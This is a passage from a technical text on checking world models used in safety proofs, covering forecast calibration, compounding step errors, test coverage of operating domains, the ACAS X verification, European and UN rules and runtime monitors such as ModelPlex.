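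All four histograms are essentially flat. The unfocused forecaster's errors in opposite directions cancel over many days. Hamill's forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but the cumulative distribution of its PIT values never differs from the uniform distribution by more than 0.0032.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the 90% interval | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
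| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Both scores rank the ideal forecaster first and the climatological one last, and the interval widths give the same order. But this ranking depends on having a better forecaster for comparison. If testers had only the climatological forecaster, its observed log score of 1.75 would seem to confirm its forecasts, because the expected score would be 1.77 if N(0, 2) were the true distribution every day.

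A forecast can be right on average but badly wrong in the cases that matter for safety. When μ is 2, the outcome has a 16% probability of exceeding 3, but the climatological forecaster gives it 1.7%. A braking model that lumps wet and dry roads together has the same weakness in the rain. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models, makes the same point about rare, safety-critical subgroups.

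Testers can catch this by drawing a separate histogram for each condition they suspect. The climatological forecaster's histogram for days with high μ slopes steeply. The method works only if someone recorded μ, or at least whether the road was wet.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the process. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses whether it rains. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can keep the forecasts miscalibrated by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping the day dry otherwise. But if the forecaster may pick forecasts at random, and Nature must choose each day's weather before seeing which forecast was picked, the forecaster can make the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies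 shrink towards zero whatever Nature does.

Foster and Vohra give a short proof in their later survey. The forecaster may choose only from the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1, and its loss is the calibration part of the Brier score. Suppose Nature announces the random strategy by which it will choose the weather. The forecaster can then calculate each day's probability of rain and forecast the nearest allowed value, which keeps the expected loss below 1/k over a long enough game. The minimax theorem implies that a player who can do this well against every announced strategy has a single random strategy that does as well against all of them, announced or not. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing any meteorology.

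In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of observations and rarely rejects a correct forecaster. The same minimax argument works because any random mixture of processes that might generate the data is itself a process that the forecaster could have predicted. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the research that followed and describes it as "strategic hypothesis testing".

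These theorems don't imply that a wrong model will usually pass. The forecaster in the 1998 theorem adjusts the forecast after every outcome, whereas a braking model might always give weak braking a probability of one in 10,000. If the true rate is one in 500, 10,000 stops will produce about 20 weak ones instead of one. In the more general theorems, the ignorant forecaster may write down a complete model in advance, but has to draw it at random from a collection designed to defeat the test. The guarantee applies to the random draw, so any particular wrong model in the collection can still fail badly on the data that arrive.

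The results imply that when a model keeps recalibrating itself in operation, a long record of agreement between its forecasts and the outcomes may show only that the updating rule works. Foster and Vohra contrast calibration, which ensures that past forecasts match past outcomes, with a stronger property called merging, which ensures that forecasts of the future are right. A safety proof needs merging because the proof concerns future runs.

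Testers can close the loophole by demanding more from the model than a forecast of the next outcome. According to *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), there are tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass, but they have to use predictions conditional on data not yet observed. A fully specified world model supplies these predictions because it gives a probability for every continuation. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs such a test, although exposing an ignorant forecaster can take an extremely long time. Testers can also close the loophole by restricting the models they will consider. If every admissible braking model must use one constant probability, a forecaster cannot pass by shifting forecasts, and simple counting works.

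### How one-step errors accumulate

World models usually predict one short step at a time, and a verifier chains these predictions together to compute the probability of a crash over a whole journey. Even if a model passes every check on single steps, that probability can be far from the true value.

The natural measure of error here is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the model's distribution for the next step is within ε of the true one, the two share at least 1 − ε of their probability. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that each further step preserves at least this fraction of what the two still share. (They state the result with a distance twice as large.) After n steps the shared part is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the probability of an event can be off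 by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the bound on the difference between the model's probability and the real one is 0.63. If a verifier has proved that the probability of a crash in the model is at most 0.0001, this guarantees only that the real probability is at most 0.6301. Reducing the 0.63 to 0.0001 for the same n would require an ε of about one in ten million.

Lobel and Parr show that the bound can't be made tighter, using an example with two states, which for the vehicle could be "safe" and "crashed". In the model, the vehicle always stays safe, but in reality it crashes with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers. The model's one-step probabilities are off by only 0.001, but after 1,000 steps the probability that the vehicle has crashed is 0.63 in reality and 0 in the model.

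The same (1 − ε)ⁿ appears in the guarantee from Dalrymple and colleagues, where ε is the chance that the model is wrong at a given step. A standard construction called a coupling connects the two meanings of ε. If the total variation distance between two distributions is at most ε, one value can be drawn from each, in a linked way, so that the values differ with probability at most ε. "The model is wrong at this step" can then mean that the two values differ. Testers can therefore use total variation distance to estimate ε, but the limit is hard to establish because it must hold from every state a run can reach, and test data give an average over the states that the tests visited.

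Real errors often accumulate more slowly than this, because some push towards a crash and others away from it, and the controller may gradually correct a small error in speed. But a verifier can't assume this without evidence about how errors behave over many steps.

### The cost of confirming that a model is close

Suppose a model predicts which of k outcomes comes next. Computer scientists have worked out how many independent samples it takes to check the prediction, and the number depends greatly on what the check is meant to establish.

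The question that takes the fewest samples to answer is whether the true distribution equals the model's exactly or is at least some fixed distance away. With k possible outcomes, the number of samples needed is proportional to √k. If the model gives every outcome the same probability, for example, testers can count how often two samples coincide, since any unevenness in the true distribution makes coincidences more likely. Coincidences appear even in small samples, as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday.

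But no model is exactly right, so a test for equality will reject every model once it has enough data. A more useful test checks whether the model is close enough. In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) study how many samples it takes to tell distributions within one distance of the model from those beyond a larger distance. If the larger distance is twice the smaller, the number of samples for a distribution over k outcomes grows as k/log k, only a factor of log k below the number needed to learn the whole distribution.

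Counting coincidences no longer works, because a few moderately wrong probabilities can produce as many extra coincidences as a great many slightly wrong ones, even though the total distance is quite different. Testers have to estimate the sum of the errors over all k outcomes, which requires observing most of those outcomes. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017) prove in *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance* that the best possible estimator with n samples performs about as well as simply comparing frequencies with n ln n samples, so it reduces the number of samples needed by no more than a logarithmic factor.

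A vehicle model might have five variables, such as speed, grip, load, brake temperature and distance. If each is divided into 20 levels, there are 3.2 million possible outcomes. The requirements below leave out constant factors.

| Question | Growth with k | For k = 3.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model exactly right, or far off? | √k | 1,800 |
| Is the model close, or twice as far off? | k/ln k | 214,000 |
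| What is the true distribution? | k | 3,200,000 |

These figures assume that the distance ε is large. All three sample counts grow as 1/ε², so checking for an ε of 0.001 multiplies them by a million. They also cover only the next step from a single starting state. In practice the next state is usually close to the present one, which leaves far fewer likely outcomes, and Canonne and colleagues show that the number of samples needed falls accordingly. Even so, no test fleet will establish an ε of one in ten million for a model with many variables by sampling alone.

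### Checking only what the specification mentions

A team can avoid much of this work by testing fewer quantities. If the specification concerns only whether the vehicle stops in time, the team can simulate whole stops, measure real ones, and compare the two distributions of stopping distance. Dropping a variable never increases the total variation distance, so errors that don't affect stopping distance disappear from the comparison. One-step errors that cancel during a stop disappear too.

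Measuring the distribution of stopping distances directly takes much less data than checking a one-step model from every state. By a standard inequality, about 18,400 independent stops are enough to estimate every probability of the form "the vehicle stops within y metres" to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, however complicated the dynamics are. But the result applies only to the controller and mix of conditions that the team tested. If someone changes the software, the team has to measure the distribution again, whereas a one-step model that is accurate from every state can support proofs about any controller.

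Testing whole stops also reveals dependence between steps, which one-step checks easily miss. Suppose the deceleration in each 0.1 s step of a stop is normally distributed with mean 8 m/s² and standard deviation 1 m/s². If the steps are independent, the average over 25 steps has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², so an average below 6 m/s² is more than ten standard deviations below the mean and practically never happens. If the deviation instead comes from the road or the tyres and stays the same throughout each stop, the average falls below 6 m/s² in 2.3% of stops. A histogram of one-step PIT values pooled from many stops is flat in both cases.

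Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend checking PIT values for dependence over time as well as checking their histogram. If a model is correct and forecasts one step ahead, successive PIT values are independent, so their sample autocorrelations should be close to zero. Forecasts k steps ahead overlap, so PIT values up to k − 1 steps apart may be related even if the model is perfect. In the braking example, the PIT values within a stop would all be equal, which is easy to see when they are plotted in order.

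Rare events need a separate check because they barely affect a histogram. With 20 bins and 10,000 stops, each bin should hold 500 values, give or take about 22. If weak braking happens once in 500 stops instead of once in 10,000, as the model predicts, the outermost bin gains only about 18 values, which is within the noise. A direct count would find about 20 weak stops instead of one. Testers should therefore count the dangerous event itself, or something close to it. If the event is so rare that a test campaign will probably contain none, they have to rely on failure-free experience, which needs a different statistical analysis.

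Near misses (stops that end within a metre of the obstacle) are useful to check because they are more frequent than crashes. A model that gets their frequency wrong is probably wrong about crashes too. Getting it right is weaker evidence that the model is right about crashes, because crashes may have a different cause, such as a burst brake line.

### Learned models of robots

Machine-learned world models often estimate their own uncertainty, and recent tests suggest that these estimates need checking at every length of prediction. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the published code and trained network of the Robotic World Model, which Li, Krause and Hutter built to simulate a four-legged robot. A follow-up version has five predictors and measures uncertainty by the spread between their predictions. This measure is meant to discourage a controller in training from entering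 situations outside the model's training data.

The spread was good at showing where errors were larger. Over predictions of up to 100 steps (two seconds), its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But the spread was far too small. If it were a calibrated standard deviation, 68% of outcomes would fall within that distance of the prediction, but only 16% did at one step and 4.6% at 100 steps. Singh notes that the model's developers never claimed calibrated intervals, and that giving the spread more weight could compensate for a constant error in it. However, the error grows with the number of steps. Correct coverage requires multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368.

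Singh traced the problem to the design. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. After every step, the program also replaces their predictions with the average, which prevents disagreement from building up. Letting each predictor continue from its own output raised the coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%.

Each predictor also produces a standard deviation σ of its own, which collapses towards zero during training because the scoring rule isn't proper. The program draws a sample from the predicted distribution, which has mean μ, and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. The expected penalty is

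(μ − y)² + σ²,

so a smaller σ always gives a better score, however uncertain the outcome. In a test on artificial data with known noise, this rule put σ at about 1/22 of its true value. Training with a likelihood, which amounts to the log score, brought it within 2%.

Rescaling the spread separately for each prediction length restored the 68% coverage on the published network. Two standard deviations should cover 95%, but at 100 steps they covered only 84%, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. With Singh's own rebuilt models, tested on recordings not used to train them, rescaling succeeded in only 72 of 180 combinations of recording and prediction length. The data were also limited, because the published file's 10,000 time steps contain only 20 non-overlapping runs of 400 steps, and overlapping runs are not independent evidence.

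The model with the best one-step accuracy can be the wrong one to choose. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) compared ways of training the same simulator. Networks trained to predict a single step did better at one step, but after two seconds their errors were 2.6 times as large as those of networks trained on longer predictions. Removing 30% of a network's weights left 90% of its skill at one step but only 39% at two seconds. More accurate predictions didn't ensure a better controller either. Singh made 18 adjusted copies of the published network, all of which predicted a physics simulation better than the original at one and eight steps. Controllers trained inside 13 of them failed to walk in that simulation. The audit covers one robot, one gait and no real hardware, but it gives a clear reason not to approve a simulator based on its one-step errors.

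*Towards Safe World Models* recommends measuring how coverage changes as predictions get longer, instead of reporting a one-step average. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates its uncertainty limits on whole trajectories. Separate runs can be exchangeable even though successive steps within a run are not.

A change of controller can spoil calibration even if neither the model nor the physics changes. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested a published model that predicts features of the next camera image from a robot arm's movement. Its errors were larger for larger movements. They set 90% prediction limits using a sample with mostly small movements. On a sample with mostly large movements, those limits covered 55% of the outcomes.

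The repair is to weight each calibration error by

w = (how often the new controller makes this movement) / (how often the old one did).

Weighting by w makes errors from large movements count for more, and it returned coverage to 91%. Estimating w from examples of both samples worked just as well, without outcomes from the new controller. But at the strongest shift, 500 calibration samples were only as informative as about 73 equally weighted ones, because a few large movements had most of the total weight. Limiting the weights to 5 increased the effective sample size but reduced coverage to 84%.

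Mittal and Gupta created the shift by resampling the same 192 recorded movements, so the physics was identical by construction, and they tested only one-step predictions. A new controller also reaches new states over longer runs, and the weights have to correct for those too. If the old controller never made some movement, that movement's frequency, which is the denominator of its weight, is zero, so reweighting can't make up for the missing data.

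## How much of the operating conditions the tests cover

A team can't correct afterwards for conditions its tests left out, so it has to compare the tested conditions with the operating regime, the range of conditions in which people intend to use the system. Engineers specify this regime as an operational design domain (ODD). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving system is designed. It can include limits on weather, geography, time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic. ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development, gives the example of a driving system restricted to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions.

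The limits in an ODD can depend on one another. The braking vehicle's ODD could allow 20 m/s on dry roads but only 18.8 m/s on wet ones, the highest speed from which it can stop within 45 m at 5 m/s². WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the guidance on new UN rules, calls for wording that recognises such links between the values of different attributes.

"Coverage" can mean four different things. Suppose the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) includes speeds up to 20 m/s on dry and wet roads, and 15% of its stops will be on wet roads. A team tests it at every speed, but only on dry roads.

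| Sense of coverage | What the team counts | Result for the dry-road tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | The tested share of each variable's range | Speed 100%, wet roads 0% |
| Combinations | Cells with at least one test, using ten speed bands and two surfaces | 10 of 20 |
| Probability mass | The share of future stops that will fall in tested cells | 85% |
| Hazards | Listed dangers that some test could reveal (high speed, wet road, worn tyres, dirty sensor) | 1 of 4 |

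The team can truthfully report that its tests cover the full speed range, and the vehicle will still crash in the rain.

### Ranges and combinations

When there are many variables, tests can cover most of each variable's range and still miss most of the ODD. If the tests reach the middle 90% of the range of each of ten variables, the box they span contains only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the ODD's volume. The tests may also leave parts of that box empty. For example, a team could report covering the full range of both load and speed without ever testing a heavy load at high speed.

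The team exposes gaps in coverage by dividing each variable into levels and counting the combinations, called cells. Ten variables at ten levels each make 10¹⁰ cells, and testing them all at one test a minute would take about 19,000 years.

Pairwise designs are a cheap compromise. They include every combination of levels for any *two* variables, of which there are 4,500 in this example. One design numbers the variables k = 0 to 9 and the levels 0 to 10, with one level to spare. For every i and j from 0 to 10, it has a test in which variable k takes the level

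(i + kj) mod 11,

the remainder after dividing i + kj by 11. Because 11 is a prime number, any two variables take each pair of levels exactly once in the 121 tests. (Where a test calls for the spare level, the team can use any real one.) No design can manage with fewer than 100 tests, since two variables alone have 100 pairs of levels.

Pairwise designs can miss faults that occur only when three or more conditions combine. The 121 tests cover at most 14,520 of the 120,000 possible three-condition combinations, so they miss at least 87.9%. The missed combinations may include one that causes a crash, such as a heavy load, hot brakes and a wet road.

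A team can also use physics to rule out cells. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) does this for VerticalCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The initial grid has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 = 6.1 million cells for four of the five variables, about three times the 1.97 million recorded states available to fill it. If two aircraft are about to pass each other at very different altitudes, they can't collide in the time left, so nobody needs to test those cells. Arguments like this reduced the space by about 60%, and the method lists the cells that remain untested.

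Stefani and colleagues remove a cell only if it is provably impossible or not critical, and keep it when they are unsure. They also suggest merging related variables, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, but warn that this can hide differences that matter for safety. For example, light snow and light rain may belong to the same class of precipitation but affect braking very differently.

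Their method counts a cell as covered once a single recorded state falls inside it. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, citing Voas's model of software faults. In that model, a test reveals a fault only if it reaches the fault, the fault then corrupts the system's internal state, and the corruption shows up in an output. Covering a cell ensures only the first of these conditions.

### Between the tested points

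One test says something about the rest of its cell only if the model's error can't change too quickly. Let e(x) be the real stopping distance minus the predicted one under conditions x. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance between conditions (mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition), then at any untested x

e(x) ≤ e(x₀) + L · |x − x₀|,

where x₀ is the nearest tested condition. Suppose the error can change by at most 0.5 m for each m/s of speed, and the team tests every 2 m/s. No speed in the range is more than 1 m/s from a test, so the error at an untested speed is at most 0.5 m larger than the one measured nearby. The vehicle's margin of 1.7 m can absorb that.

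This gets expensive as variables are added. Scale every variable to run from 0 to 1, and take the distance between two conditions to be the largest difference in any one variable. To place every condition within r of a test, a team with d variables needs at least

(1/2r)ᵈ

tests. For r = 0.05 that is 10 tests with one variable, 100,000 with five and 10¹⁰ with ten. Halving r with ten variables multiplies the number by 1,024.

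The bound fails if L is too small for the untested region. A car braking from 20 m/s with deceleration a stops in 200/a metres. Between 7 and 8 m/s², typical of a dry road, this distance changes by at most 4.1 m for each m/s². A team that took this value of L from its dry-road tests would conclude that the braking distance at 5 m/s² is at most 28.6 + 2 × 4.1 = 36.8 m, when it is 40 m. On ice, at 0.6 m/s², the distance changes at a rate of 556 m for each m/s². Tests can give a lower limit on L, but an upper limit has to come from knowledge of the system, as it did when brake engineers limited how fast deceleration could fall with speed. If behaviour jumps, no finite L exists. The racing car's laser readings jumped when a beam moved from a dull surface to a reflective one.

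### Probability mass and unlisted hazards

A grid gives every cell the same weight, although the vehicle will meet some conditions daily and others never. Coverage of probability mass corrects for this by adding up the probabilities of the tested cells. The team rarely knows those probabilities, but it can estimate how much of the probability mass its tests have missed.

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, needs only a count. Suppose the team has 10,000 records of stops in ordinary use and sorts them into types by speed, load, surface and weather. If 40 types appear exactly once, the estimated probability that the next stop is of a type not yet seen is

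40/10,000 = 0.4%.

If the team removes one record at random and treats it as the next stop, its type will be missing from the other 9,999 records only if it appeared once in the full set. Forty of the 10,000 records have a type that appears only once, so the team should expect about four of the next 1,000 stops to fit no type in its records.

The estimate assumes that the records are independent and that the next stop comes from the same source. Records from one summer can't be used to estimate how much the team has missed about winter. If a faulty logger saves every stop twice, no type appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero, even though the team has learned nothing new. The estimate also depends on how the team defines a type. If nobody recorded whether the road was wet, a stop in the rain is counted as a familiar type. The 0.4% is not a crash probability, because an unseen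 type may be harmless and a familiar one may be dangerous.

To measure hazard coverage, experts list what could go wrong, and the team counts how many of these hazards at least one suitable test addresses. The list contains only the hazards the experts thought of. The team can estimate how many are missing with a method from ecology, where researchers catch, mark and recatch animals to estimate a population. Suppose two teams work separately and list 30 and 24 hazards, with 18 in common. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30 hazards, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, the total is 24/0.6 = 40. The combined list has 36, so about four are missing.

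This works only if the hazards one team finds are no easier than average for the other team to find. Both teams will probably list the obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. For example, two teams in a hot country may list almost the same hazards and both omit ice.

### The ACAS X collision-avoidance system

The checks on ACAS X covered combinations of conditions far more thoroughly than any road test could. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X as a successor to TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft. ACAS X issues advisories to climb, descend or keep the vertical speed within certain limits. These are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The system's core is a large table that scores every possible advisory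 in each situation. Its designers computed the scores by optimising over a probabilistic model of encounters.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, built a separate world model, proved when an advisory is safe in it, and compared the result with the table. Their model is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines sudden events, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion. For an advisory to climb, they considered the lowest path the pilot can fly while still complying. The aircraft accelerates upwards at the minimum rate a until its vertical speed rises from v to the required speed u, and then holds that speed. Its height after t seconds is

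vt + at²/2 until it reaches u, and ut − (u − v)²/2a from then on.

A pilot who complies will be on this path or above it. The advisory is therefore safe if, at every moment, the other aircraft (the intruder) is either more than 500 ft away horizontally or more than 100 ft below the path. Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no near collision can occur in the model if every advisory meets this condition. They then extended the proof to pilots who respond late and may accelerate the wrong way before they do. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) builds on the basic theorem and notes that such models are safe only under certain assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts.

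The main assumptions are:

- The pilot begins to comply within 5 s of a first advisory, or 3 s of a strengthened one, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter or a third of gravity.
- Both aircraft fly straight as seen from above, and the intruder's vertical speed never changes.
- There is only one intruder.

When an advisory calls for a climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s), a pilot in level flight who responds after 9 s instead of 5 ends up 100 ft lower than the model allows. That is the entire vertical distance between a safe pass and a near collision. Pilots may also not comply at all. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. A model in which pilots always follow the advisory cannot represent that accident.

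Jeannin and colleagues checked the table at all 648 billion states for which it stores scores, each a combination of seven variables. This took a cluster of 480 processor cores about eight days. They repeated the check for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another available advisory passed.

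The first safety condition for ACAS X required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. About 15 billion of the 196 billion states checked this way were counterexamples. Many were false alarms, because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later to avoid disturbing pilots more than necessary. A weaker condition therefore accepts an advisory if a later one can still correct it. Under this condition, the full table had between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

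These counts are easy to misread. With the smallest accelerations, the number of counterexamples *fell* from 266 million to 32 million as the assumed delays grew, which seems to suggest that slow pilots are safer. But a state counts only if a better advisory exists, and a slow pilot leaves fewer states in which one does. The number of states in which no advisory passed rose from 11.0 billion for the quickest and most predictable pilot to 14.2 billion for the slowest and least predictable one. (Some of those states may be safe anyway, because the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary.)

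One counterexample to the stricter condition is simple enough to check by hand. Two aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and will meet in 20 s. The first, which has ACAS X, is climbing at 33 ft/s. The intruder is 600 ft higher and descending at 25 ft/s. If neither pilot acts, the first aircraft will pass about 560 ft above the intruder. ACAS X issues an advisory not to climb. If the pilot levels off immediately at the minimum acceleration, the aircraft gains only another 68 ft while the intruder descends 500 ft, so they pass about 32 ft apart. A later advisory could still prevent this. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was correcting it in a later version.

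Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification because they checked only the stored states, and ACAS X interpolates between them. At the edge of the table, neighbouring values of relative altitude are 4,000 ft apart. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, which real sensors don't provide. A later proof, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre too.

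The comparison assigns no probabilities to the 648 billion states, so it can't show how often ACAS X would fail in service. To estimate that, developers simulate encounters in the proportions they expect. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built statistical encounter models from radar records for this purpose. Jeannin and colleagues note that such simulations include details their proof leaves out, but cover only a finite number of cases and give no formal guarantee.

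The cited 2008 encounter model is for cooperative aircraft, which carry transponders that reply to radar signals. Many gliders and small drones have no transponder, so records of these replies contain no encounters with them. A Good–Turing estimate wouldn't reveal the omission, because it covers only the kinds of traffic that could have appeared in the records. Developers need another source of data for aircraft without transponders, such as GPS tracks from gliders. The recorded pilots were also flying without ACAS X, and may fly differently with it.

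### What European rules require

Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance for machine learning, test data should cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Stefani and colleagues point out that the guidance doesn't define that level. It suggests dividing the ODD into small boxes, but in a trial, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace left the size of the boxes unspecified and judged coverage by looking at a plot. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the ODD must also guide the selection and collection of the data used to develop the system, before testing begins.

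EASA is basing new rules on this guidance. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) announced the first proposal, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to the separate branches of aviation.

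For road vehicles, the 2022 EU regulation lets the manufacturer set the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), but the vehicle must be able to recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light level and road markings. The manufacturer derives test scenarios from the ODD, using both recorded data and expert knowledge of hazards. In critical scenarios, the tests should cover all reasonably foreseeable values, not only those in existing databases. This rule is sensible because the radar records have gaps. Assessors may set minimum thresholds for coverage, but the regulation gives no figures.

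The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment, adds requirements for vehicles that park themselves. It organises its tests largely around hazards. For example, testers take the smallest object the system must detect and place it behind a curve, at the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The approval authority can demand further scenarios from within the ODD.

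The United Nations is introducing similar rules. In June 2026 its vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, draft UN Regulation 185, takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, when the United Nations (2026) notified them. The other requires manufacturers to describe an ODD's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to a law firm's summary of the draft, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety argument, its management processes and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in UNECE's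 *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

The EU regulation does contain some fixed numbers. Its rule for road users who cut in resembles the UN rule for lane-keeping systems. It also assumes braking at 6 m/s², and it applies regardless of environmental conditions. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the other road user was visible for long enough and the time to collision is above 1.64 s. On the wet road in the example, where the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², it would need 1.92 s, so it can't comply by braking alone. If the vehicle has no other way to avoid the collision, the manufacturer has to exclude such roads from the ODD, and the vehicle must then recognise when the road is too wet.

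## Detecting during operation that the model no longer fits

A vehicle that must stay off very wet roads needs a way to detect when it is on one. Engineers do this with a runtime monitor, a program that compares measurements with the world model while the system operates. When the two disagree, the monitor triggers a fallback, such as slowing down or stopping. A monitor has to check only the run in progress, which is much easier than checking every possible run in advance, but it must detect the mismatch early enough for the fallback to work.

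### Three questions a monitor can ask

A monitor can check whether an input is unusual compared with the data used to build the model, whether the model's prediction was wrong, or whether the proved property is at risk of being violated. The results of these checks can differ, as in the braking vehicle example.

| Situation | Unusual input? | Wrong prediction? | Danger of a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
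| Driving at 20 m/s on a dry road with snow-covered fields on both sides | Yes | No | No |
| Braking from 10 m/s on a wet road that looks dry to the sensors | No | Yes | No |
| An obstacle comes into view only 30 m ahead, at 20 m/s on a dry road | No | No | Yes |
| Braking from 20 m/s, 45 m from an obstacle, on a wet road that looks dry | No | Yes | Yes |

In the second case, the brakes are weaker than the model allows, but the vehicle stops in 15 m. In the third, the brakes work as modelled, but the vehicle crashes because it does not start to react at 45 m, the distance assumed in the proof.

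An alarm that monitors the proved property itself goes off too late to be useful, for example when the vehicle has already touched the obstacle. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) make this point in *ModelPlex* about a water tank that must not overflow. They look instead for the first sign that the tank has stopped behaving like its model.

### From a proof to a check on two measurements

ModelPlex starts from a hybrid model like the one for ACAS X. In the tank's model, x is the water level and m the maximum. The controller repeatedly chooses a flow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε litres per second, and the level then changes at that rate for at most ε seconds. The upper limit on f prevents the tank from filling up before the controller runs again. The method has five steps:

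1. **Prove the model safe.** A theorem prover shows that the level always stays between 0 and m, however often the loop repeats.
2. **Ask whether the real system is following the model.** The proof covers every run of the model, so the monitor needs to know whether some run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the new one.
3. **Reduce this to arithmetic.** Searching through loops and differential equations would take too long during operation. The prover therefore replaces the loop with a single pass and the differential equation with its solution, and removes every condition that always holds.
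4. **Check the remaining conditions during operation.** With a plus sign for new values and t⁺ for the time since the last measurement, they are

   −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

5. **Switch to the fallback if any condition fails.** For the tank, the fallback is to drain water.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars, describes the method as finishing the proof at runtime. The slow work happens beforehand. For a ground robot that avoids obstacles, the prover took about 23 seconds to derive a check on the controller's commands. A computer can evaluate the check's 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators almost instantly.

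For the braking vehicle, the condition after the brakes come on is v⁺ ≤ v − 6t⁺ until the vehicle stops. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the speed must fall from 20 m/s to 19.4 m/s or less by the first check. On the wet road it falls only to 19.5 m/s, so a monitor with perfect instruments raises the alarm at that check.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem shows that every measured state is safe if the model has a valid safety proof, the run begins in a state that the proof covers, the monitor knows the exact value of every variable that the model changes, and every pair of successive measurements passes the check. The model may be wrong about other days and other roads, as long as this run has followed it.

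This guarantee covers the moments measured so far. Two other monitors address future behavior. A controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect and replaces it if it is unsafe, so the controller can be unverified software. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes using this method to put a verified "sandbox" around controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

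A prediction monitor determines whether the system could become unsafe before the next check if the physics deviated from the model by no more than a set limit. If it could, the fallback takes over immediately. The limit is necessary because no monitor can guarantee anything about a system that could behave in any way between two measurements.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank whose controller runs every two seconds. At 4 s, the controller commanded too large an inflow, and the controller monitor rejected the command before it took effect. At 12 s, an extra inflow of 0.05 began that was not in the model. The controller monitor could not detect this because the commands were fine. The monitor that compares measurements with the whole model detected it at 14 s, one control cycle later, while the tank still had enough room for the fallback to work.

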